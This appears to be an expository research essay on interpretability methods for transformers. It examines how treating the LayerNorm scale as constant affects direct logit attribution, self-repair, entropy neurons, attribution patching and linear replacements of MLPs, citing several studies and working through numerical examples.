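Attribution graphs and the detached Jacobian both treat the LayerNorm scale as a constant. Many other interpretability methods do the same, on the assumption that LayerNorm in a trained model does little more than multiply by a fixed number. This assumption holds fairly well for most ordinary text, less well when researchers delete part of a model to see what that part does, and not at all for a few neurons in the last MLP.

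### The near-constant assumption

There are two ways to treat the scale as a constant. Direct logit attribution records the scale at each token and reuses it, which is harmless if the researcher's intervention hardly changes the scale. Other methods replace the scale with one average for all tokens, which also requires the scale to be nearly the same at every token.

The intuition behind the assumption is that LayerNorm is approximately linear in high-dimensional spaces, where random changes hardly affect a vector's length, as explained above. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, credit this intuition to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. But Baroni and colleagues quote Nanda as calling LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", and he co-wrote two of the studies described below that found exceptions.

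Dunefsky and Cohan also tested how much LayerNorm matters. Their method takes a difference between two logits, such as "she" minus "he", and works backward through the model to find a direction earlier in the residual stream that raises it. They computed this direction with and without LayerNorm's gradient. For predicting pronouns, telling C code from Python code and predicting a politician's party, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.998 to 0.999, an angle of two to four degrees.

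This is unsurprising, because LayerNorm's gradient removes only two directions, and a random vector has only a small component along each. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that the expected angle for a random direction in $d$ dimensions is less than $2\arccos\sqrt{1-1/(d-1)}$, which is about five degrees for $d=512$. They acknowledge that the directions a model uses may not be random.

The result applies only to the gradient's direction. The gradient's length is inversely proportional to the length of LayerNorm's input, which varied widely between layers in the measurements, so any constant used for it has to be set separately for each layer.

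Another of their experiments suggests that a nearly exact direction can still give the wrong size of effect. They took prompts that lead the model to associate men and women with different occupations, and added their gender direction to the residual stream at the male names. If the model were linear, the amount they added would have given each male prompt the score of the matching female prompt. The average score moved from −2.9 to −0.5, only 30% of the way to the female average of 5.0. Doubling the amount brought it to 4.9. Later attention and MLP layers may well cause much of the shortfall, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of LayerNorm alone.

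### How much the scale varies

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports, based on earlier measurements, that the LayerNorm scale in GPT-2 varies little from one text to another. The exceptions are the first position in a text and the end-of-text token that separates documents, where the scale tends to be much larger. Heimersheim therefore computed two averages for each LayerNorm, one for first tokens and one for the rest, using 16 prompts, which were enough for his purposes.

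The exception at the first position is large. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 in the third layer, nearly ten times the length of the vectors at other positions. Since the stream has 1,024 dimensions, a length of 3,600 corresponds to a scale of roughly 110. If LayerNorm divided this vector by the average scale of ordinary tokens, the result would be almost ten times too long.

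An error at the first token can affect the whole text, because attention heads attend to it heavily. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of all heads in the original model give it at least 30% of their attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head often puts most of its weight there when no other token is relevant to it.

Unmodified GPT-2 Small clearly depends on LayerNorm's division by a scale. When Heimersheim replaced every scale with a constant at the same time, the model broke irreparably. Its loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20 nats, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. However, he could replace the scales gradually while fine-tuning the model, and he takes this as evidence that the common practice of freezing them probably doesn't hide important behaviour.

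This dependence can exist even when the scale varies little on ordinary text. LayerNorm corrects errors in length at every layer, so a stream that is 20% too long comes out at the usual length. If constants replace the scale everywhere, the next layer instead receives an input that is 20% too large, and its output may make the stream even longer. A small spread in the intact model therefore doesn't guarantee a small spread after the replacement. Freezing each token's recorded scale is much safer, because it reproduces the original run exactly until the researcher changes something.

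### The error from deleting one attention head

Direct logit attribution (DLA) uses those recorded values, and Baroni and colleagues measured how far off it is. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they computed the true direct effect by subtracting the head's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and letting the last LayerNorm recompute its scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c).$$

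DLA divides $c$ by the scale from before the subtraction instead. Baroni and colleagues compared the two on the logit of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute effect:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | DLA error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39% to 75% |
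| After fine-tuning that replaced all scales with constants | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The intervals for the first two models overlap heavily, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have made DLA any worse. The value for the LN-free model must be zero because DLA and the true direct effect have the same formula when the scale is constant.

The scale can vary little between tokens and still cause an error of half the effect, because deleting a head shortens a token's residual stream and so changes that token's scale. The spread between tokens doesn't measure this change, which would occur even if every token had exactly the same scale before the deletion.

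Let $\rho$ be the old scale divided by the new one, and let $\ell_{\text{rest}}$ be what everything except the head contributes to the logit at the old scale. Before the deletion, the logit is $\mathrm{DLA}+\ell_{\text{rest}}$ (leaving out constant biases). Afterwards it is $\rho\,\ell_{\text{rest}}$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{DLA}-\mathrm{DE}=(\rho-1)\,\ell_{\text{rest}}.$$

A 2% change in the scale therefore causes an error equal to 2% of what everything else contributes, which is usually far more than one head contributes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives an equivalent formula and gives typical sizes. In many models, a head's direct effect is notable above 1 and rarely reaches 4, while the logits of two tokens can differ by 10 or more.

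Suppose that the rest of the model contributes 10 to the correct logit, and that deleting any one of four heads changes the scale by the same 2%:

| DLA estimate | True direct effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

By Baroni and colleagues' measure, the error is 35%, which is the sum of the errors (0.8) divided by the sum of the absolute effects (2.3). DLA is off by only a ninth for the strongest head, but it misses the effect of the weakest one entirely. A head with an estimate of 0.1 would have an actual effect of −0.1. Most heads contribute little to any given logit, so the weak ones can dominate an average like this. DLA is more reliable for finding the few heads that strongly promote a token than for telling whether a weak head promotes or suppresses it.

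An ordinary head can cause a 2% change. If its output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, it has to be about a fifth as long as the whole stream. A tenth is enough if the output has a cosine of 0.24 with the whole stream.

The same reasoning reconciles the large DLA error with Dunefsky and Cohan's cosines of 0.998. Suppose the direction that raises a logit has a cosine of 0.06 with the stream. LayerNorm's gradient removes this overlap, leaving a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.998. Suppose also that a head's output has a cosine of 0.04 with the logit's direction and 0.3 with the stream. The head's effect is proportional to 0.04 with a frozen scale, but to $0.04-0.06\times0.3=0.022$ with the gradient, so freezing the scale nearly doubles the estimate. This happens even though the two directions are almost identical, because they differ along the stream, and the head's output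 overlaps much more with the stream than with the logit's direction.

One reason for caution about the 49% is that adding the same number to every logit doesn't change a model's predictions. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit at each position to remove such shifts. In a raw logit measurement, rescaling the stream also rescales the part of the logit that all tokens share, so some of the resulting error doesn't affect the predictions.

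### Self-repair through the final LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect while studying self-repair. Deleting a component often changes the output by less than the component's direct effect, and the difference is called self-repair. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The usual explanation is that later components compensate for the loss.

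"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair for individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of general text per model. It replaced each head's output with the output that the same head produces on unrelated text, which keeps the activations more realistic than setting the output to zero. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

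Even heads in the last layer of Pythia showed self-repair. In these models, attention and the MLP in each block work in parallel on the same input, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Any self-repair there must come from LayerNorm.

Rushing and Nanda studied one such head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. The final scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. A smaller scale enlarges what the remaining components contribute to the logits, which partly offsets the loss of the head's contribution.

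They suggest that the scale falls because components often have outputs that point in similar directions. On a token where this head strongly promotes the right answer, other components are probably promoting it too, so their combined outputs make the stream longer. Removing one of these outputs shortens the stream, and replacing it with an unrelated output doesn't restore the length.

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the repair comes from LayerNorm by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributing the remainder to the final scale. Their main figure is about 30%. They usually describe this as LayerNorm's repair divided by the head's direct effect, but in the discussion they describe it as LayerNorm's share of all self-repair. The two are equal only if the repair is complete.

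The 30% figure also depends on how Rushing and Nanda averaged. LayerNorm's repair, as a share of the direct effect, can be huge on tokens where the direct effect is small, so they limited the share to between 0% and 100% on each token before averaging. Shares of 400%, −10% and −20% on three tokens would count as 100%, 0% and 0%, which average 33%. They point out that their result could mean that the repair exceeds the direct effect on 30% of tokens and is negligible on the others. They advise treating 30% as a sign that the effect exists and is sizeable, which seems right.

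The name "self-repair" is misleading for this part of the effect, because the final LayerNorm would amplify the remaining contributions after any deletion that reduced the norm of the residual stream. The model didn't learn to compensate for missing heads. Much of the rest of the effect comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

Of the three methods, setting a head's output to zero usually changes the scale most. Doing this to a last-layer head can shorten the residual stream by around 5%, which would raise a contribution of 10 from the other components to about 10.5 and completely hide a direct effect of 0.5. Baroni and colleagues' test also subtracts the whole output, so their 49% error probably overstates DLA's error when a head's output is replaced with a realistic one. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, however, all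 three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda recommend that researchers either avoid zero ablation or freeze LayerNorm when they remove components. Freezing makes sense for measuring what a head writes toward a particular token. It gives the wrong answer about what the model would do without the head, because LayerNorm in the running model would rescale the remaining activations.

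### Deleting the largest activations

In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) froze the scale after a much more drastic deletion. They studied models in which only some layers use ordinary attention. The other layers use linear attention, which needs less computation because it summarizes earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. As in ordinary transformers, a few entries of the first token's vector are vastly larger than the rest. In these hybrids, those entries peak just before each layer with ordinary attention.

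Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token to zero before each of the eight ordinary attention layers in two models, labelled 340M and 1.3B by parameter count. The tasks were extracting facts from documents (FDA and SWDE) and completing answers to questions (SQuAD and NQ). Zeroing four random other entries made almost no difference to the average scores, but zeroing the four largest had a greater effect. Normalization is one obvious possible explanation.

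These models use RMSNorm, whose denominator depends mostly on the largest entries. If four entries hold 99% of a vector's squared length, deleting them reduces the denominator to a tenth, and every remaining entry becomes ten times too large. The real vectors are about this uneven. The median combined length of the next four largest entries was only 7% of that of the deleted entries in the smaller model and 17% in the larger.

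Su and colleagues repeated the deletion with each denominator frozen at its earlier value, to separate the effect of this rescaling from that of losing the entries. The remaining entries then kept their normal size at that point, and everything afterwards ran as usual. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | 340M, intact | 340M, deleted | 340M, deleted and frozen | 1.3B, intact | 1.3B, deleted | 1.3B, deleted and frozen |
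|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 38.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 64.8 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| SWDE | 30.5 | 2.3 | 29.7 | 53.1 | 41.4 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD | 27.3 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 37.5 |
| NQ | 19.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 11.7 | 21.1 |
| Mean | 28.9 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 47.1 | 28.9 | 22.3 |

In the smaller model, freezing recovered about 44% of the lost accuracy, but almost two thirds of this recovery came from SWDE. In the larger model, freezing lowered the mean further, from 28.9% to 22.3%. The rescaling therefore worsened the damage in the smaller model and partly offset it in the larger one. Most of the loss remained in both models with freezing, so Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling can't account for all of it.

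A plausible reason for the opposite signs is that both versions give the attention heads a first-token vector unlike any in training. When RMSNorm recomputes its denominator, the heads receive a vector of normal length made up of entries that are usually negligible. When the denominator is frozen, they receive a vector close to zero. Which does more harm probably depends on how the heads in a particular model use the first token.

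The experiment deletes the most extreme entries at the most extreme position in two hybrid models, which is far from ordinary use. But it gives a reason not to use a frozen run as the "clean" version of a deletion, because with changes this large, freezing the denominator replaces one unnatural input with another.

### Confidence neurons

Some neurons change the scale of the final LayerNorm in normal operation, without interventions such as deleting heads or large activations, and this seems to be their main effect.

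Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but hardly any effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so it should shrink any that serve no purpose. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out what these neurons are for. The paper calls them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

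GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns a 768-dimensional vector into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that the matrix's singular values drop almost to zero for the last dozen or so directions. A vector along these directions has nearly no effect on any logit, however long it is. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into this small subspace.

Such a vector still makes the residual stream longer, so the final scale rises and the prediction becomes less confident. For example, suppose a model has logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens, and a neuron adds an orthogonal vector three quarters as long as the stream. The scale rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=1.25$, so the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0.

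| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the neuron | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability with the neuron | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Change in loss if this token is correct | +0.07 | −0.33 | −0.73 |

The ranking of the predicted tokens stays the same. The neuron raises the loss a little when the model's first choice is right and lowers it by more when that choice is wrong. The neuron is useful if it is active mainly when the model would otherwise be too confident.

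DLA can't detect this effect. It multiplies the neuron's output by the unembedding matrix, and the result is close to zero for every token, so the neuron looks irrelevant. In the formula for the DLA error, the neuron's own contribution is close to zero and the whole effect is in $(\rho-1)\,\ell_{\text{rest}}$.

Stolfo and colleagues tested how much individual neurons affect the loss through the final LayerNorm scale. They set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the scale recomputed and once with it held at its original value. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results differed substantially, and in some cases holding the scale fixed removed most of the effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, the two results did not differ significantly.

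The result for the random neurons is good evidence for the assumption that the LayerNorm scale is nearly constant, at least for single neurons. Most of these neurons write short vectors, so replacing their activations hardly affects the scale. Attention heads write longer vectors, and the DLA test deleted their entire output, so the larger error in that test doesn't contradict the neuron result.

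Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues limited its activation to its average, the loss mostly fell slightly where the model's prediction was right and rose where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that the second copy was easy to predict. When they limited the neuron's activation during the second copy to its average in the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. When they forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped nearly to its level during the first copy. Induction heads here thus both make the model predict the repeated token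 and activate a neuron that reduces the model's confidence in that prediction through LayerNorm.

Stolfo and colleagues found broadly similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Llama uses RMSNorm, which keeps the division, so the mechanism is the same. In Llama 2 7B, fixing these neurons at their average values changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed the most likely token.

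If the neurons act only through the scale, they should have no effect in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in the original GPT-2 Medium, a fine-tuned version that kept LayerNorm, and the LN-free version. The same three neurons stood out as confidence neurons in all three models. Setting each neuron's activation to its average raised the loss in the original model, most of all for neuron 3144, but had no effect in the LN-free model. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to their training settings, so fine-tuning itself may explain part of the change in the LN-free model.

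The LN-free model is also more confident than the original and less well calibrated. The average entropy of its predictions is 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy, is 0.034, compared with apparently 0.019 in the original (the paper prints 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020). Losing the confidence neurons probably contributes to this, but Baroni and colleagues doubt that it is the whole explanation because the increase in confidence is so large. They suggest that the attention and MLP layers may also estimate uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

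## What errors in gradient approximations show

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model determine an answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A fast version uses gradients to approximate the change in output, and researchers can also use its errors to locate a model's nonlinearity.

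### Activation patching and attribution patching

A popular test case is indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Chen and colleagues used. The clean prompt is a sentence about a trip to a store by John and Mary, in which John gives someone a bag. It stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Let $f$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Copying an activation $a$ from the clean run into the corrupted one has the effect

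$$\Delta=f(x_{\text{corr}};\,a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-f(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

Each activation needs its own run of the model, which quickly becomes expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once with the gradient:

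$$\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}).$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

The estimate is exact if $f$ is an affine function of the patched activation. Otherwise, with $\delta=a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}}$, the error is

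$$\Delta-\Delta_{\text{attr}}=\int_0^1\big[\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}}+t\delta)-\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})\big]\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

The error therefore measures how much the gradient changes along the straight line from one activation to the other. A small error doesn't prove that the rest of the network is linear, because changes in the gradient can cancel along the way. Effects along the line can also cancel, so that the full patch has little effect even though the gradient at the starting point is large. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small that react strongly partway through a patch but hardly matter once it is complete. They still look important when judged by the gradient at the starting point.

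The choice of $f$ can also affect the approximation error. A logit difference is linear in the logits, but the log probability that Kramár and colleagues use includes the final softmax, which is another possible source of error even though it is outside the blocks.

### LayerNorm as the first suspect

Nanda compared the two methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The gradient estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads, for their queries, keys, values and patterns, and for most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream and for the first MLP. The residual stream result surprised him because he had expected the estimates to be almost perfect near the end of the model, where little remains to be computed except LayerNorm and a linear map to the logits.

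He blamed LayerNorm's zero derivative along its own input vector. This has little effect when a patch replaces a single head's output, but when a patch replaces the whole residual stream, the gradient doesn't capture the effect of removing the old vector.

How much this matters depends on how similar the two vectors are. Suppose that only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the patch, and that the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$. If the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean one, the true effect of the patch is 6 and the gradient estimate is $3+3c$. When the vectors are orthogonal, the estimate is half the true effect. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, it is 5.7, which is 5% too low.

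Nanda suggested holding the LayerNorm scale constant in the backward pass, provided that the model doesn't use LayerNorm for any real computation. Kramár and colleagues worked out when this would help, using a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Freezing the length gives no error if the new vector is as long as the old one. It is also more accurate than the gradient when the cosine between the two vectors is below one half, except in some cases where the new vector is very long. At higher cosines it is often less accurate.

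For example, suppose the new vector is 10% longer than the old one, and errors are measured on a scale where the normalized vector has length 1. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.3, the gradient's error is 0.71 and the frozen version's is 0.10. If the cosine is 0.95, the gradient's error falls to 0.06, while the frozen version's stays at 0.10. Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing would generally be unhelpful for patches to single heads and neurons but probably helpful for patches to the whole stream. They left it to others to test this on trained models.

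LayerNorm doesn't obviously explain the failure at the first MLP. Nanda thinks this MLP works mostly as an extension of the token embedding. Tokens are discrete, so there is no particular reason for the model to behave linearly between "John" and "Mary".

### Patching a model without LayerNorm

If LayerNorm were the main source of error, attribution patching should be more accurate in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect-object prompts with varied names, places and objects. They compared the original GPT-2 Small, a version with ordinary fine-tuning and a version without LayerNorm. They patched the residual stream before each block, where they expected the estimates to be particularly poor.

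For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all token positions, then subtracted the LN-free model's total from that of the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had reduced the error. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the twelve layers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.024, so the average is roughly one standard error below zero. The original model gave very similar results. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they now suspect that the transformer's other nonlinearities are responsible for the errors.

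This is good evidence that removing LayerNorm doesn't make GPT-2 Small easier to approximate on this task. It is weaker evidence about how much of the approximation error in the original model comes from LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm, changes in the length of the residual stream vector reach the attention scores and the MLP's hidden units, so removing it may eliminate one source of error and enlarge two others. A more direct test would be to keep the original model and freeze LayerNorm's scale only in the backward pass.

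The prompts may also be an easy case for LayerNorm. Clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the names they contain, so their residual streams could have a high cosine similarity at many positions, in which case the zero derivative would cause little error. Patches between unrelated texts might give a different result. The test covers one small model and one task, and it patches only whole residual streams, which are the patches most likely to disrupt all downstream computation.

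### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found more direct evidence that the softmax is a source of error in gradient approximations. They studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and patched individual queries, keys, values and head outputs at each position. Unlike Nanda, they copied activations from the other prompt into the clean run, which tests whether an activation is necessary for the right answer rather than sufficient. They then compared each activation's rank by true effect with its rank by gradient estimate.

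In Pythia-12B, on a pair of prompts asking which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, the gradient approximation ranked many important activations far too low. Most of these were queries and keys, and patching many of them changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if the softmaxes were saturated.

Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient for everything after it. If $A_k$ is the original attention weight on position $k$ and $A_k^{\text{patch}}$ is the weight with the patched query or key, the new estimate is

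$$\Delta_{\text{fix}}=\sum_k\big(A_k^{\text{patch}}-A_k\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k}.$$

In the earlier example, a head prefers one of two tokens by a score gap of 5. A patch that closes the gap lowers the favoured weight from 0.993 to 0.5. If moving all the head's attention from one token to the other changes $f$ by 4, and the rest of the model is linear, the true effect of the patch is about 2.0. The plain gradient gives 0.13, and the corrected estimate matches the true effect.

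Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the correction greatly reduced the number of important activations that the gradient missed. Because it replaces only the softmax's derivative with an exact calculation, the improvement can't come from better treatment of the MLPs or LayerNorm. This is the clearest evidence that approximation errors provide about any single operation.

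Kramár and colleagues' result still doesn't give the softmax's share of the total error, because they looked at ranks and didn't check how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. Their correction also applies only to the softmax immediately after the patched query or key. When an early head's output is patched, the gradient still passes uncorrected through the softmaxes of all the later heads.

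Ranks can also exaggerate small nonlinearities. Suppose an activation raises $f$ by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is $1.0-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found neurons that the gradient had missed, apparently for this reason. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect. They reduce the problem by repeating the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, so that the two effects no longer cancel in every estimate. With attention activations, however, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction.

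### The MLP's share

In their neuron experiments, Kramár and colleagues patched each neuron after its activation function because the rest of the model is more linear from that point. The measured error therefore excludes the neuron's own GELU but includes the GELUs of later layers. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts, but this recommendation reflects where they patched more than how linear MLPs are.

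They propose a correction that would isolate the activation function. It uses the gradient to estimate the change in a neuron's input, computes the neuron's new output exactly, and uses the gradient again for the rest. They suggest it for patching the connections between components, but they report no figure for it because their experiments patch the components themselves. Nanda guesses that attribution patching works badly when a few MLPs matter a lot, but calls this a speculation with limited empirical support.

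Another option is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients. With enough points, this recovers the integral in the error formula, and so the exact effect of the patch. For the head with a score gap of 5, closing the gap lowers the weight by 0.493. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimate of 0.033, while the average over five evenly spaced points (gaps of 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5) gives 0.494.

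Averaging gradients along a path corrects for the nonlinearity of the softmax, the activation functions and LayerNorm all at once, so a better estimate shows that the gradient changed along the path but not which operation changed it. Measuring the MLP's share would require updating the slopes of the activation functions along the path while keeping the other derivatives at their starting values.

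### Correcting for interactions

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, correct several operations separately and then drop the corrections one at a time. Their aim is different, though. They want to estimate what happens when many components change together, and they modify the backward pass in three places:

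- They recompute each softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the differences between scores and makes the attention weights more even.
- They hold the LayerNorm scale constant.
- They divide the gradient by 2 wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

The softmax correction is for what they call attention self-repair. If a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and both have the same value, removing either one's score shifts all the weight to the other and leaves the output as it was. Only removing both has an effect. The gradient with respect to a score $s_j$ shows why it vanishes here:

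$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j}=A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k\,(g_j-g_k),\qquad g_k=\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k}.$$

If all the tokens with substantial attention weight contribute equally, the differences $g_j-g_k$ between them are close to zero. Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential attention weights and found them in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

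In these cases a single patch has no effect, so the gradient estimate for it is accurate. Under saturation, however, the patch has a large effect that the gradient fails to capture. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to estimate the joint effect depends on the causal question.

Their main benchmark also tests joint effects. It keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the activations on all the others with those from a different prompt, and scores how well the model still performs. They build on the gradient method from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, which applied attribution patching to connections. That method scores 0.93 on average across the benchmark's models and tasks. Averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs raises the score to 1.56, and the three corrections raise it to 2.13. On a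 second score, which ignores whether a connection helps or hurts, the corrections do about as well as path averaging.

For three combinations of model and task, the benchmark also has results for patching every connection individually:

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
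| Plain gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Gradient averaged along a path | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Three corrections | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Activation patching has no approximation error for single connections, yet in Qwen it scores lower than two of the gradient methods. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method estimates single patches accurately.

The tests that drop one correction at a time use the related task of finding the input tokens that matter most for an answer. The scores below measure how much the prediction weakens when the highest-ranked tokens are removed, averaged over six datasets. Higher scores are better.

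| Model | All corrections | No softmax correction | LayerNorm scale not frozen | Products not halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

LayerNorm appears to matter more than the softmax in four of the five models, which is nearly the opposite of what the patching experiments suggest. But removing many tokens is a much larger change than patching one key, and freezing the scale tends to help with large changes. The comparison also depends on how good each correction is. Raising the temperature to 2 is a rough fix that Edin and colleagues chose by trial, so the small loss from dropping it doesn't show that the softmax is nearly linear.

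Halving matters most in four of the five models, and its effect depends on the size of the change in the same way. In Edin and colleagues' example, the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input, so their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, and halving it gives the right answer. If the input falls only to 2.7, the product drops by 34.2. The gradient estimate is then 36, and halving it to 18 makes it much worse. The result also doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP, because Edin and colleagues halve products in both.

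These experiments don't support a ranking of the three operations. For a patch to a single query or key, the softmax that follows is the best-documented source of error. For a patch to the whole stream, the algebra suggests LayerNorm is the source, but removing it from GPT-2 Small didn't improve the approximation. The errors also aren't on a common scale, because Kramár and colleagues compare ranks, Baroni and colleagues add up errors in a logit difference, and Edin and colleagues score the removal of many tokens at once.

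## Replacing trained MLPs with linear maps

Replacing an operation is a blunter test than approximating its gradient. If a model still predicts text about as well after one affine map, the same for every token, replaces a trained MLP, then that MLP's activation function is mostly unnecessary for the model's predictions. Balogh (2026) tried this on six models in the preprint *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* and concluded that most of what MLPs compute is nearly linear. His measurements are useful, but they support a weaker conclusion.

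### One layer at a time

Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model. At each layer he recorded the vectors $v_n$ that entered the MLP (after LayerNorm) and the vectors $y_n$ that came out, and fitted a linear surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_n\|y_n-(Wv_n+b)\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2,\qquad \lambda=0.01.$$

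Whipp solved for the linear map exactly instead of training it. For the second MLP of GPT-2 Small, the exact solution explains 95% of the variance. A linear layer he trained by gradient descent to imitate the same MLP explained only about 25% after 3,000 steps. From that result alone, one could wrongly blame GELU for variance that the optimizer failed to capture.

Balogh then put the surrogate in the MLP's place, left every other weight alone and measured perplexity on held-out text. Layers count from 0.

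| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1 to 23 | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | +0.4% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | +8.6% (layer 5) | +118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | +3.1% (layer 12) | +28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | +7.4% (layer 6) | +31.7% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

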